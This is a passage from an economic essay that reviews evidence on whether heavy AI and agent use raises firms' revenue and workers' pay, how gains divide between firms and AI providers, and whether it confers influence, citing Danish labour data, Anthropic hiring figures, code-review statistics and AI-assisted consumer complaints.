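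The teams are more interesting as evidence about power. Mollick writes that they intrude on the work of legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments, which leads to "brutal political infighting". If three people can do a department's work, its manager has something to lose. The fights show that leverage can threaten other people's control inside a firm, but Mollick doesn't say who won. It could easily be the managers, who approve budgets and decide what the small team may work on.

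The extreme case is a company with one human. Bot Mutiny quotes the Anthropic study's scenario of start-ups in which a single founder directs swarms of agents and earns billions. That would concentrate income, but Wilmers and colleagues present it as a possible future and don't claim to have observed such a company.

### Do heavy-using firms pull ahead?

After adjusting for inflation, Anthropic's revenue per employee in its fifth year was two to four times that of Google in 2003 or Meta in 2009, when those companies were the same age. Heavy use of agents may have let Anthropic grow with fewer people. But its revenue per employee would be high even if its staff worked without AI, because demand for its product grew very quickly and it has to spend a large part of its revenue on computing, which doesn't appear in a count of employees.

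*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides a more useful comparison, between ordinary employers. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official employment records. The survey covered 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and office clerks. Many similar workplaces had made different choices about AI, so the researchers could compare how they changed after ChatGPT appeared.

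Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had the same trends in employment, wage bills, hiring and departures as other workplaces, even when the employer also provided a company chatbot and training. If AI had helped heavy adopters take business from their rivals by the end of 2024, at least some of them would probably have hired more people, unless AI also let them serve the new customers with the same staff. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check revenue or profit because their Danish data on firms' finances ended in 2022. They cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, which found that most firms had adopted generative AI but saw limited effects on employment or revenue per worker.

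The evidence above concerns chatbots or generative AI in general, but by 2026 the leading firms had moved to agents. The heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's business customers generate far more tokens per user than typical firms, but token counts don't measure growth in profits or market share. *Working with AI* (2026), by Anthropic's economists, draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. If so, a firm can't copy a rival's success just by buying the same subscription, and a lead might last. But the sample included only Anthropic's customers, and people who have just reorganised their workplace tend to think it was worth doing.

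A few accounts suggest that heavy use gives firms a lasting advantage over others, but none of these studies tests this. A test would require several years of accounts from firms with different levels of agent use, and those levels would have to differ for some reason other than good management.

### Does AI use raise pay?

Humlum and Vestergaard also provide strong evidence about individual workers, comparing the earnings, hours and wages of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch, up to December 2024. The estimated effects were all close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users, for those who reported large productivity gains, and in each of the 11 occupations.

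Users may still have gotten more done. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. In workplaces that did none of this, about 7% used them daily. Of all users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. Employers may have received more work for the same pay, or workers may have overestimated their savings, as developers in METR's study did.

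A small effect on pay could still have gone undetected. Bick and colleagues' survey found time savings equal to 2.2% of all American work hours in May 2026, or about 5% of the hours of the 45% who used AI. After Norway's broadband rollout, firms passed on roughly a fifth of graduates' extra output in wages. If employers shared the gains from AI in the same proportion, a typical user's pay would have risen by about 1%, which is within the Danish margin of error. By the same calculation, someone who saves an hour in an eight-hour day would have gained about 2.5%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of such a pay rise among workers who reported substantial gains, though estimates for a smaller group are less certain.

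Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared, particularly into IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Perhaps AI gave them expertise they had lacked for better jobs. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try a new tool and to look for a new job, and people who change jobs often get a raise. AI use may therefore have raised some people's earnings by helping them switch, but too few switched to affect the average.

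If it is real, it would spread income more widely. Ruth could use a chatbot to learn enough to get a better-paid job in IT support without gaining any power over anyone.

Pay also depends on who gets hired. Early-career employment has fallen in occupations that AI could affect. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but it was just as large at workplaces that hadn't adopted chatbots, so adopting chatbots probably didn't cause it there, at least until the end of 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market by the summer of 2026. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. McCrory's finding is more credible because Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about lasting job losses.

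Yet at Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, while the junior share of other hires barely changed. About a third of the machine learning managers and a fifth of the software engineering managers said in April that they had cut hiring because of AI. Claude customers interviewed by Anthropic also reported reduced hiring but few layoffs. The Danish and Anthropic findings can both be right, because agents were rare in 2024 and Anthropic adopted them much earlier than most firms. If Anthropic's pattern spreads, AI's effect on pay will fall mainly on people who were never hired, and a comparison of employed users with employed non-users would miss it.

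It would also change who has bargaining power. Managers at Anthropic now look more for judgement and autonomy than for technical expertise. Experienced people with these qualities could ask for more money, especially if firms stop training replacements. They would probably do so before agents could replace them too.

### Who keeps the gain?

Records from He and colleagues make it possible to estimate how the gains from AI divide between a firm and the company that sells it AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer who submitted pull requests rose from $42 to $856. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request grew more than tenfold.

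Suppose a developer costs the firm $15,000 a month and made 21.2 pull requests a month before using AI, or about $700 each. If AI raises her output by 46%, she makes about ten more a month, which would have cost about $6,900 without AI. Anthropic receives $856 of this, or 12%, and the firm keeps the rest unless it raises her pay.

But the extra pull requests may be worth much less than the old ones, since releases grew far more slowly than code in Demirer and colleagues' data. If each extra one is worth a fifth as much, the total gain is about $1,400, and Anthropic receives 62% of it. Users pay the AI company for tokens however little the work turns out to be worth, even if they build an application that nobody downloads.

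These figures leave out the cost of other AI tools and of the time colleagues spend on reviews, both of which reduce the firm's gain. They also count the provider's revenue, not its profit, which is lower because running the models costs money. Competition may also push prices down. The calculation does show that we can't work out from usage alone how the firm and the provider split the gain, because the same bill could be a small part of the gain or most of it. For the same reason, evidence that users are productive can't settle whether owners will gain more than users.

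At Anthropic, many of the heaviest users may also be part-owners. The study recommends that technology firms give their workers stock, on the grounds that AI adoption can hardly be good for workers with no financial stake in its success. If an Anthropic engineer who runs ten agents becomes rich, most of the money will probably come from her shares, which someone who runs ten agents equally well at a company that pays only a salary wouldn't have.

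### Does any of this buy influence?

The clearest change in control in these records is small. At the company studied by He et al., coworkers could object to a pull request before it became part of the product. As the number of pull requests tripled, the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

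A developer whose code nobody reviews decides what goes into the product, at least until something breaks. Her influence has grown because she can now produce more code than her colleagues have time to check, so heavy AI use can turn into control without anyone contesting it. But most of the decisions were about ordinary features and bug fixes. The company also chose to allow unreviewed changes and could require human review again at any time. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which suggests either that nobody was abusing the freedom or that fewer people were looking for problems.

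Mollick also suggests that when teammates share one AI and give it conflicting instructions, power may lie with whoever works hardest to convince it. The ability to instruct an AI would then be a source of influence over colleagues. He cites a benchmark from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere that examined what happens when one teammate pushes an AI hard, but a benchmark can't show how often people in real teams gain influence this way.

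Outside firms, the best-documented case involves ordinary people and banks. Americans can complain about a bank, lender or other financial company to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency that forwards each complaint to the company for a response. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) analyses 687,241 of these complaints from January 2022 to August 2024. The share written with substantial help from AI had reached 15.3% by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch, and levelled off at 17.7% in August 2024. These are lower bounds, because the detection method misses AI text that people edited heavily. The method also wrongly classified about 1.5% of complaints from before ChatGPT as AI-written, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

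More than one complaint in six came from someone who used AI in a dispute with a financial company. This is the opposite of a small group of experts getting ahead, because a customer who wins a refund from a bank exercises a little power over an institution with far more money and lawyers.

Whether AI helps people win is harder to establish. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes research by Sang and Bae, whose observational data and experiments showed that complaints drafted with ChatGPT differ measurably in their language. The agency's database also records whether a company closed a complaint with relief, so researchers can compare outcomes for complaints written with and without ChatGPT. But people who use ChatGPT may also document their grievances better. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only the wording of a complaint, but its participants don't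 have to pay the refunds, so they may judge complaints differently than companies do. The evidence shows that consumers use AI against financial companies, but at most suggests that they get more money by doing so.

Some of their gain might also come from other customers. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 complaints and has a fixed budget that lets it grant relief to only 200, however persuasive the complaints are. If 180 people write with AI and are 1.5 times as likely as the others to succeed, about 28% of them get relief. The success rate of the 820 who write without AI falls from 20% to 18%. The bank pays the same total, so AI has moved money from customers who don't use it to customers who do. If the bank instead judges each complaint on its merits, clearer complaints would cost it money and customers as a group would gain.

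Banks and other companies can also use AI agents to answer 1,000 complaints, each with a careful, legally sound refusal. Customers moved first because they needed only a free chatbot, whereas a bank has to change its procedures, so an early advantage for customers might not last.

Complaints are easy to study because one record contains both the request and the response. Court cases and public consultations produce similar records, and researchers could estimate how much AI-written text they contain in the same way. This method would probably miss the most important users, because it works best on text pasted straight from ChatGPT. If a lobbying firm has agents analyse every line of a bill and lawyers rewrite the result, its clients might win more often, but its submissions would contain almost no trace of AI use.

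The studies of output and pay also don't test whether leverage leads to power over public decisions. Demirer and colleagues didn't ask whether productive developers became influential, and Humlum and Vestergaard's records cover jobs and earnings but not decisions. None of these researchers studied heavy users' influence in courts, legislatures or regulatory agencies.
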